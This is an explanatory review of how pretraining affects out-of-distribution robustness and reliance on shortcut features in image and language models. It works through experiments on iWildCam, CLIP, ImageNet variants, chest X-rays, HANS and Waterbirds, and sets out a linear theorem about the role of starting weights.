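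The pretrained models were BERT and several related transformers. The older models included ones based on simple word counts and LSTMs, which are networks that read a text one word at a time. In rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% on unfamiliar text, while the score of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rose slightly. After training on telephone transcripts, a BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another with 81.4% accuracy on new telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

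Higher ID accuracy doesn't explain all of this. Models trained on the long film reviews had similar accuracy on new reviews of the same kind but differed on the critics' reviews, where the pretrained transformers did best.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because the older models also had a different design and the team did not train a transformer from scratch. Many of the older models used pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words. One set of vectors, GloVe, was trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. BERT's pretraining also trains the layers that combine words, while a model built on word vectors has to learn how to combine them from the new task's data.

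Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller gaps between ID and OOD performance. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa learned from more text.

### Image networks under 172 shifts

The largest of these studies, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks. It used 36 datasets, including sketches, paintings, wildlife photographs and tissue slides, to form 172 pairs of a training set and an OOD test set. The networks came in nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows average error rates for five of the designs.

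| Network | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT (transformer) | 10.1% | 36.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 11.1% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 12.4% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 12.4% | 40.6% |
| DenseNet-169 (convolutional) | 14.5% | 44.3% |

Even with pretraining, the networks made about three times as many errors on OOD data as on ID data. ViT-B had more pretraining data than DeiT and Swin but did worse than both, so a larger pretraining set doesn't guarantee a better result. The networks also differ in design and training method, so it is hard to attribute the differences in their error rates to any one cause.

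The relation between ID and OOD accuracy depended on the shift. From clip art to sketches, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy in a clear linear trend. From sketches to photographs, networks with nearly identical ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy. From information graphics to quick hand drawings, all the networks failed. Between two wildlife cameras, the two accuracies showed no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, so the reversals others have found may be uncommon in ordinary test sets.

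The study included no networks trained from scratch, so it can't measure the benefit of pretraining directly. One indirect sign of a benefit is that, among networks with equal ID accuracy on the new task, those that had done better on ImageNet tended to have higher OOD accuracy. Better pretraining could explain this, but so could a better network design that improves performance on both ImageNet and the OOD data.

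### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies do include networks trained from scratch. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested shifts one at a time and in combination, on both real-world datasets and artificial ones in which the researchers controlled every change. The table gives average accuracy. CausIRL-M is a training method designed for OOD generalization.

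| Method and data | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, artificial data | 62.4% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-18, real-world data | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| CausIRL-M, artificial data | 57.6% | 80.8% |
| CausIRL-M, real-world data | 48.9% | 65.9% |

Pretraining raised accuracy in every row, by 8 to 23 points. The comparison does not hold in-distribution accuracy constant, so some of the gain may reflect general competence. Spurious correlations were harder for the models than any other single shift, and than some combinations of other shifts. Large pretrained models did well on artificial data, but their advantage was often limited on real-world data.

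In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two networks on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. One of the tasks was to outline organs and tumours, scored by the Dice measure, which rates the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's from 0 to 100. Across 34 datasets without a deliberate shift, the better network beat nnU-Net, a strong system trained from scratch on each dataset, by 1.9 points. None of the earlier pretrained models in the comparison beat nnU-Net. These scores measure accuracy on familiar data, so they don't show whether pretraining also made the networks more robust.

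Pretraining on medical images doesn't guarantee robustness after fine-tuning. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compared a new method that keeps the pretrained model's features fixed with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning only its later part. The new method did significantly better than both on every dataset. According to the paper, this is because the fine-tuning loss measures errors only on familiar data, so it doesn't reward robustness.

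### The amount and variety of pretraining data

On iWildCam, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect, with little evidence that its content mattered. Content should matter if pretraining works by covering conditions that the new task's data lack. In one experiment, they varied the diversity of the pretraining images while keeping their number constant. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories and drew the images in each from 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes. Effective robustness was the same in all three cases. It was also the same whether they pretrained on ImageNet or on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs that seems much better suited to identifying wildlife.

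How finely the pretraining labels were divided had a modest effect on robustness. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered robustness slightly, and merging them into 37 made no further difference. Robustness fell again with 17 classes, but even networks pretrained with five classes were clearly more robust than those trained from scratch.

Beyond some point, more pretraining data stopped helping. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Some had been trained on 400 million images, about 300 times as many as ImageNet has, yet they fell on the same line as the ImageNet networks. These results may be specific to this task. On satellite images and some pairs of image styles, pretraining gave no effective robustness.

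Tests on sketches lead to a different conclusion about variety. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning, by choosing the class name that best matches the picture, and it recognizes sketches far better than ImageNet networks do. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) trained versions of CLIP on six collections of captioned web images and found that no collection produced the most robust model on every test. The version trained on pictures from the stock image company Shutterstock did best on sketches, while a different collection worked best for ObjectNet, another test of object recognition. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet, all six showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the newer set.

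CLIP might recognize sketches simply because it has seen them before. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But many other sketches remained in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats.

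Some of the same researchers later removed the whole style from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from a large web collection. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each.

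| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. At every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on the unfiltered collection. However, training on more photographs did reduce the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy.

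Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether training on other image styles can replace training on the style being tested. They varied the mix of styles while keeping the training set similar in size. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs recognized 19.5% of sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, and adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%. Variety therefore helped with an unseen style, but much less than examples of that style did. It did not help with quick hand drawings, which the network represented very differently from the other styles.

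When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of other classes to the training data, accuracy on the tested classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes sketched in training. They then used sketches of things that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

The iWildCam and CLIP results are compatible. The iWildCam test images are photographs, so pretraining on almost any large set of photographs may supply the features needed to classify them. Sketches differ from photographs in ways that a model can't learn from more photographs. The CLIP experiments also had no fine-tuning stage, so they show how pretraining data shape a model but not how much of the effect survives fine-tuning.

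### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and found a similar contrast between two tests. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of about 51,000 sketches, some pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, none exceeded 1.80 percentage points, although the largest had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

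Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining helps only with out-of-support shifts, which bring inputs that the old distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones. In an in-support shift, any input from the new distribution could also reasonably have come from the old one. This means that p_ref(x) > 0 wherever p_shift(x) > 0, where p_ref(x) and p_shift(x) are the probabilities of input x before and after the shift. Only the frequencies change, as when cats move from mostly indoors to mostly outdoors. They also apply this idea to satellite images and hair colour.

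### What the starting weights decide

The argument for this rests on a linear classifier that predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. It learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training examples. The theorem has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W that has fewer dimensions than the input space, and the loss must have a minimum. With a suitable step size, the weights then converge to

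ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W),

where w_init is the list of starting weights. The term w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

The proof has three steps:

1. As in the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, every update is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to W never changes.
2. This perpendicular part has no effect on the score of any training input. The rest of the weights therefore move exactly as they would if it were zero.
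3. Within W, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has a single lowest point, w*. Gradient descent reaches that point wherever it starts.

For example, suppose every training input is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If 88% of the examples at (1, 0) are positive and 88% of those at (−1, 0) are negative, the loss is lowest when the first weight is 2, because a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The second coordinate is always zero, so the second weight, w₂, keeps its starting value.

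Now the classifier meets the input (1, −2), whose true label is positive. Its score is 2 × 1 + w₂ × (−2) = 2 − 2w₂, which gives these results:

| Second weight | Score for (1, −2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, left over from a random start | −1 | Wrong |
| 0, from pretraining | 2 | Right |
| −1, from pretraining on data where this direction is informative | 4 | Right, with more confidence |
| 3, from pretraining on misleading data | −4 | Wrong, with more confidence |

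All four classifiers give the familiar input (1, 0) a score of 2, so no test on familiar data could distinguish them. They differ on the unfamiliar input, which a classifier gets right only if w₂ is below 1. A random starting value for w₂ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would be too high in about 16% of runs.

The last row shows that pretraining can make matters worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which does not. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

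### How far a linear theorem reaches

For images, the theorem is best read as an analogy in which the missing directions are features, such as lighting or drawing style, that hardly vary in the training data. Taken literally, it would predict no benefit from pretraining, but some pretrained networks do much better on sketches. A 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and ImageNet's training images, of which there are about 1.28 million, almost certainly vary at least slightly in every direction, so no perpendicular part would remain for the starting weights to decide.

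An input can also lie outside the support but inside the subspace. In the example, the input (5, 0) never occurs in training, so it is out-of-support, but it lies on the first axis, where the training data alone determine the score. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that pretraining affects every out-of-support shift.

The loss has no minimum when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. If every example at (1, 0) were positive and every one at (−1, 0) negative, increasing the first weight would always lower the loss, so training would keep increasing it. Once it passed 3, the classifier would label (1, −2) correctly, even with the second weight still at 1.5. Longer training can therefore outweigh a bad starting weight, as long as the unfamiliar input still contains a feature that was predictive in training.

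More importantly, unlike in the theorem, a deep network's loss can have many minima. Two networks that fit the same training data can give different answers even to new inputs of a familiar kind. Starting weights could therefore matter for in-support shifts too, so the claim that pretraining cannot help with these shifts is less certain than the claim that it can help with others. Deep networks also use the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so fine-tuning changes their response to both and can reduce the robustness gained from pretraining.

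Weight decay also affects the outcome, because it shrinks weights that receive no training signal. In their experiments with artificial shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 passes through ImageNet at a high learning rate. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that weight decay would have reduced an untrained weight to less than a billionth of its starting value. Fine-tuning lasted only eight passes at a much lower learning rate, which would have left at least about three quarters of an inherited weight. By the theorem's logic, the network trained from scratch would then have almost nothing in the missing directions, like the classifier with a second weight of 0. Any advantage of the pretrained network would have to come from useful inherited weights, as in the row with −1, rather than from removing random ones.

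Another reason the calculation is only approximate is that the experiments used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the update to each weight separately. The resulting updates need not be sums of multiples of the training inputs, so the first step of the proof doesn't strictly hold.

### Four artificial shifts

With artificial shifts, researchers know by construction whether the new inputs lie within the support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four of them by altering ImageNet:

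| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are common and 500 rare | The common and rare classes swap | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

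For the baseline, they trained one design of vision transformer from scratch and recorded its accuracy at many points during training. They then fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of the same design, one of them CLIP, in several ways. The pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness on the two in-support shifts but substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support shifts, which is consistent with the theorem.

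Changing the strength of the bias mostly left the in-support result unchanged, but pretraining did help somewhat when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. The shift was still in-support because random tints could appear in training, but they were rare. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a shift like this is close to out-of-support, and that a pretrained network generalizes better from the few exceptions. If so, the boundary between the two types of shift is gradual and depends on how many of these rare examples the training set contains.

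The fine-tuning settings also mattered. Starting from CLIP's own classifier and training only briefly or at a low learning rate gave effective robustness even on the spurious tint. These networks had learned less of the bias, but they were generally less accurate on both the training distribution and the shifted one.

### Dividing natural shifts by support

Natural shifts usually mix both types. For example, a few sketches look almost like photographs, but most do not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore divided each of three test sets into an in-support and an out-of-support part. The test sets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions.

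For each test set, they trained a classifier to tell its images from 100,000 ImageNet images. Bayes' rule turns the classifier's output into a ratio of probabilities:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(test set | x)] × (number of test set images / number of ImageNet images).

They called an image out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2, meaning it was more than five times as likely under the shifted distribution as under ImageNet.

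The pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images in ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R than on the in-support ones. On ImageNet-V2, they had very little on either kind of image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 looks so much like ImageNet that accuracy is lower on it because its images are harder rather than unfamiliar.

The out-of-support images were also generally harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To control for this, the team measured each image's difficulty by how many of 77 networks trained from scratch got it wrong. They then weighted the out-of-support images to match the mix of difficulties in the in-support images. Effective robustness on the out-of-support images fell, but on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R it stayed well above the in-support figure.

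### How reliable the division is

A low probability ratio doesn't mean an input is missing from the training distribution. In the example of cats and dogs, suppose the share of cats outdoors rises from 10% to 90%. The ratio for a typical photograph of an outdoor cat is then 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. The method would classify the photograph as out-of-support, although the training data contain many like it and the shift is in-support by definition. The method detects inputs that have become much more common, including entirely new ones.

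Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-labelled 1,000 images from each of the three test sets, which gives a way to check the division. The last column shows how many they judged to be natural images, mostly photographs.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Share in-support | Natural images, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | 19.2% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | 0.3% | 4.9% |
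| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The two methods test different things, since a photograph can be unlike anything in ImageNet. But the figures for ImageNet-V2 are suspicious. The method put four fifths of the ImageNet-V2 images outside ImageNet's support, yet Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that the in-support and out-of-support images are hard to tell apart by eye. The classifier may have relied on small differences in how people collected the two datasets, which have little to do with recognizing objects. The lack of any benefit on the "out-of-support" part of ImageNet-V2 is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

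The in-support part of ImageNet Sketch has the opposite problem. It contains only 162 images, so one network's measured accuracy can easily be off by up to 8 points in either direction. Averaging over 55 networks removes only some of this uncertainty, because they were all tested on the same images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested the method after training it on their own labelled web images. When they required 98% of the images it selected in a validation set to be correct, it found 41% of the renditions in a separate test set but at most 8% of the photographs. With a less strict threshold, it recognized more than 90% of the photographs. So the method is good at picking out images that are clearly renditions, but less dependable at finding images that certainly belong with the photographs, which is closer to what the in-support part requires.

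It is also difficult to call the result extrapolation, because an image outside ImageNet's support may lie well inside that of the pretraining data. Several of the 55 pretrained networks learned from web collections, and at least 7.9% of the web images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined were renditions. A network pretrained on web images may do well on sketches because it saw many of them before fine-tuning. This fits the theorem, in which inherited weights help only if pretraining gave them good values, but success on sketches is then weak evidence of how the network would handle styles that neither dataset contains.

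The four artificial shifts avoid the problems of the division, so they are better evidence that the benefit depends on support. But they cover only tints, flips and class frequencies, and were tested on only one network architecture.

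## Whether pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts

Several studies have found pretrained networks that rely less on shortcuts. Pretraining should have little such effect if starting weights matter only for inputs outside the support of the training data, because the shifts that make shortcuts fail are usually within that support. For example, the training data contain some outdoor cats and some blond men, and only their share changes at test time.

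The argument for pretraining is that it can make the core feature as easy to use as the shortcut before gradient starvation sets in.

The argument against pretraining reducing reliance on shortcuts is that fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new task's data, so gradient descent from almost any starting point will strengthen a shortcut that helps do this. A pretrained network may even learn the shortcut sooner, because it already has good features for backgrounds, faces and printed letters.

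### Patient attributes in chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to detect heart failure in hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They first showed that a network can predict a patient's attributes from an X-ray, with an AUC of 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more. They then selected training patients so that one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In the age experiment, all training patients with heart failure were 63 or older and all the others were younger. In the test set, the attributes were unrelated to the diagnosis.

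Their transfer method starts with a network pretrained on two large public collections of X-rays. They trained this network to detect pneumonia on data without the skew, then froze everything except the head and trained a new head on the skewed heart failure data. The table gives the AUC for heart failure with each attribute as the shortcut.

| Pretraining | Layers trained on skewed data | Age | Sex | BMI | Race | Pacemaker |
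|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Public X-rays | All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Public X-rays | Head only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Public X-rays, then pneumonia | Head only | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On average, pretraining on X-rays instead of only on ImageNet raised the AUC by 0.13, freezing the layers added 0.05, and the pneumonia stage added 0.03. The 14 labels in the public collections include an enlarged heart and oedema, both signs of heart failure. Pretraining on X-rays therefore trained the network directly on core features, which general pretraining might not do.

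The study doesn't compare pretraining with training from scratch, because even the networks in the first row started from ImageNet weights. The estimates are also imprecise. The test set had 111 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure in the table runs from 0.54 to 0.77. In the race experiment, only about 1% of the 679 training patients had heart failure.

The method reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not eliminate it. Jabbour and colleagues also measured how well the network's heart failure score predicted the shortcut attribute. For sex, the AUC fell from 0.92 with the ImageNet network to 0.84 with the full method. The score still predicted sex better than it predicted heart failure, for which the AUC was 0.73.

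A second experiment added an artificial shortcut to the same training X-rays by blurring them very slightly, with a different strength for each diagnosis. When the difference in blur was easy to detect, the ImageNet network reached an AUC of 0.53 and the full transfer method 0.69, compared with 0.82 for a network trained without the shortcut. When the difference was hard to detect, the transfer method also reached 0.82.

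The team then made the blur predict pneumonia as well, so that the frozen features came from a skewed task. A weak correlation between blur and pneumonia did little harm, but a strong one removed most of the benefit of freezing for the two shortcuts that were easier to detect. Freezing layers therefore helps only if the frozen features carry little of the shortcut.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

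*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani et al., 2020) argues that pretraining helps a network learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. One of the paper's tasks, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer in the training data is nearly always yes. HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, contains pairs such as "The lawyer who called the judge resigned" and "The judge resigned", where the answer is no.

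The other task, QQP, is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut is to answer yes whenever both questions contain the same words. The PAWS test set contains pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning. The table shows accuracy on each task's ordinary test and on the test designed to make its shortcut fail.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
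| BERT, trained from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base size | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points. The pretrained models also did better on MNLI, but general competence probably doesn't explain the whole gain on HANS. ESIM, an older model without this kind of pretraining, scored 78.1% on MNLI, ten points above BERT trained from scratch, but only 49.1% on HANS.

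Of the 393,000 MNLI training examples, 727 have complete word overlap but the answer "no". To test whether such examples matter, Tu and colleagues removed "no" examples from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and once the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference. Pretraining had helped the models learn from the exceptions, but without them the models still relied on word overlap.

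The same explanation may account for the failure on PAWS. QQP contains only 247 counterexamples, and they require a finer grasp of grammar. When the team trained the models directly on about 12,000 examples of each type, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS. A pretrained network needs fewer counterexamples, but 247 were apparently too few for this task.

Longer training also helped. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. An engineer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss the later gain on HANS.

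*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with 10% or 90% spurious correlation. On one instruction-following task, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had an average accuracy of 40.1% at the lower level and 37.1% at the higher one. With ordinary fine-tuning at the higher level, the largest model scored 31.4% and the smallest 33.8%, so greater size did not help there. The results show that pretrained models can still be sensitive to spurious correlations. They do not show whether pretraining reduces that sensitivity, because all the models tested were pretrained.

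### Hair colour and 64 edited photographs

The strongest evidence against pretraining as a remedy comes from the hair colour task in CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on the full dataset, and its worst-group accuracy was hardly better than that of networks trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy.

The team then built a much smaller training set without the bias. They took photographs of women from CelebA and used an image editor to change each woman's hair from blond to another colour or the reverse, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The set contained both versions of each photograph, so only hair colour could predict the label. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on 64 of these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness.

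Networks trained from scratch on the edited photographs were also robust, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. The edited set contained no men, and the pretrained model performed better on photographs of men than the networks trained from scratch. Editing the data removed the advantage of relying on gender, and pretraining supplied features that also worked on people unlike those in the training set. Balancing the number of real photographs in each group was less effective than editing them.

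### Core features that the head does not use

A fine-tuned network that relies on a shortcut may still have intact core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained the whole network on the biased data, then replaced only the head and fitted the new one to a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Le and colleagues retrained heads in much the same way.

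For two classes, the new head minimizes

Σ ln(1 + e^(−y(w·r(x) + b))) + λ Σ|wⱼ|,

where r(x) lists the frozen features for input x, w and b are the head's weights and offset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the head drops features that don't help on the balanced data. The networks in the table started from pretrained weights. In MultiNLI, another name for MNLI, the shortcut here is that words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

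| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The large gains in the worst groups came with a drop of up to five points in average accuracy. Since the layers below the new head were frozen, they must already have contained the information it used.

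In one version of the Waterbirds training set, every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. A network fine-tuned on it was 38.4% accurate on its worst group. The same network scored 94% on images with plain grey backgrounds, almost as much as a network trained only on such images (95.5%). The first network could recognize the birds, but misleading backgrounds had more influence on its predictions.

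ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so these features may have come from pretraining. To check whether pretraining was necessary, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that join a handwritten digit to a second picture, with the digit as the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, the frozen features contained nearly all the information about the second picture that a network could learn. When the digit always matched the label, a new head still worked well if the second picture showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph. So even a network trained from scratch often learns the core feature, unless the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn.

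Pretraining may therefore matter less for acquiring core features than the first argument suggests. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that, after head retraining, features from ordinary training did about as well as features from training that gives extra weight to the worst groups. Worst-group accuracy with the new head also rose linearly with the original network's in-distribution accuracy. This suggests that better pretraining could improve the features but still leave the fine-tuned network not robust until its head is retrained.

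Sometimes the core feature is too weak for a new head to recover. In a theoretical analysis, *Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes that ordinary training learns core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. It proposes finding features in a pretrained network without using the labels, freezing them so that training on the labels can't displace them, and then learning further features from the labelled data. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) instead gives the new head features from every layer, since some are lost before the last one. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

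Retraining only the head also changes behaviour less than retraining the whole network can. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the head on images with altered textures. Training all the layers on such images gave 81.4%.

### Combining pretraining with a new head on satellite images

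If pretraining and head retraining solve different problems, using both should correct more errors than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a dataset of satellite photographs. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. The score is a network's accuracy in its worst region, so the network also has to work in regions with few training images.

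The team compared networks trained from scratch with a fine-tuned CLIP model, with and without a new head trained on equal numbers of images from each region. Pretraining and head retraining each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. Pretraining and head retraining corrected mostly different test images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

This fits the view that pretraining helps with unfamiliar conditions and balanced data reduces bias. But the overlap alone doesn't show which errors came from later years and which from uneven coverage of regions. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that ImageNet pretraining gave no effective robustness on satellite photographs, though that study used a different pretrained network and a different measure of accuracy.

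### Frozen features and biased heads

Freezing pretrained features is not enough to prevent shortcuts, though the X-ray study might suggest it is. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) show why in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* They trained networks on images that join a digit to a photograph, with the digit's class always matching the photograph's. Some networks learned from labels. Others used self-supervised learning, which teaches a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. The rest were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it.

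The team froze each network and trained two heads to identify the photograph. One learned from the biased images, and the other from images in which digits and photographs were randomly paired. They call the difference between the two heads' accuracies on unbiased test images the linear head bias:

b = (accuracy with the unbiased head) − (accuracy with the biased head).

Subtracting b from the published accuracies gives the middle column of this table, where chance level is 50%.

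| How the features were learned | Biased head | Unbiased head |
|---|---|---|
| From labels | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Self-supervised | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoencoders | 50.6% | 79.9% |

Networks trained without labels learned to represent the photographs because their training rewarded representing the whole image. But a head trained on biased data did not use those features, so with that head the networks did no better than the one trained on labels. The same should happen to a pretrained network with excellent core features if the head's training data contain a perfect shortcut that is easier to use.

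The advantage of learning without labels was less consistent on real images. With an unbiased head, self-supervised features did better than features learned from labels on Camelyon17's tissue slides (89.8% against 86.8%) but worse on FMoW (29.6% against 35.6% in the worst group). When Shi and colleagues selected the training images so that the hospital or region predicted the label perfectly, the self-supervised features did better on both datasets, by 7.5 points on Camelyon17 and 1.2 on FMoW. All these networks learned their features from the biased images, so the experiments show what training without labels can preserve but don't test pretraining on outside data.

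Jabbour and colleagues also trained a head on perfectly biased data, yet it worked fairly well, probably because the frozen features represented signs of disease more strongly than sex or age. Their network had learned to detect disease on data where detecting sex or age did not help, while the digits in the joined images remained easy to read from the frozen features.

### Whitening the features

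If the relative strength of features decides which ones a head uses, rescaling them could reduce the head's reliance on shortcuts. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tested this with whitening, a standard transformation that removes the correlations between features and gives them all the same variance.

The method finds the directions in which a layer's output varies, computes the variance λₖ along each direction k, and divides the output along that direction by √λₖ. Without whitening, L2 regularization of the head's weights is equivalent to the penalty

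τ Σ vₖ² / λₖ,

where vₖ is the head's weight on direction k after rescaling and τ is the strength of the penalty. A direction with a large variance is therefore cheap to use. Suppose a shortcut has a standard deviation of 3 and a core feature, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for using the shortcut is then a ninth of the penalty for giving the core feature the same influence on the score. After whitening, both cost the same. Even without a penalty, gradient descent favours large-variance directions when a linear classifier can separate the training data, because it tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin.

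In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues used a core feature that nearly always matched the label and a shortcut that was five times larger but matched it only 90% of the time. The rest of the input was noise. An ordinary classifier relied on the shortcut and used the noise to memorize the examples where the shortcut didn't match the label. They proved that, with many examples and even more noise features, a classifier fitted to whitened data relies mostly on the core feature. With their settings, the formula gives a typical contribution to the score of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut, regardless of the shortcut's scale.

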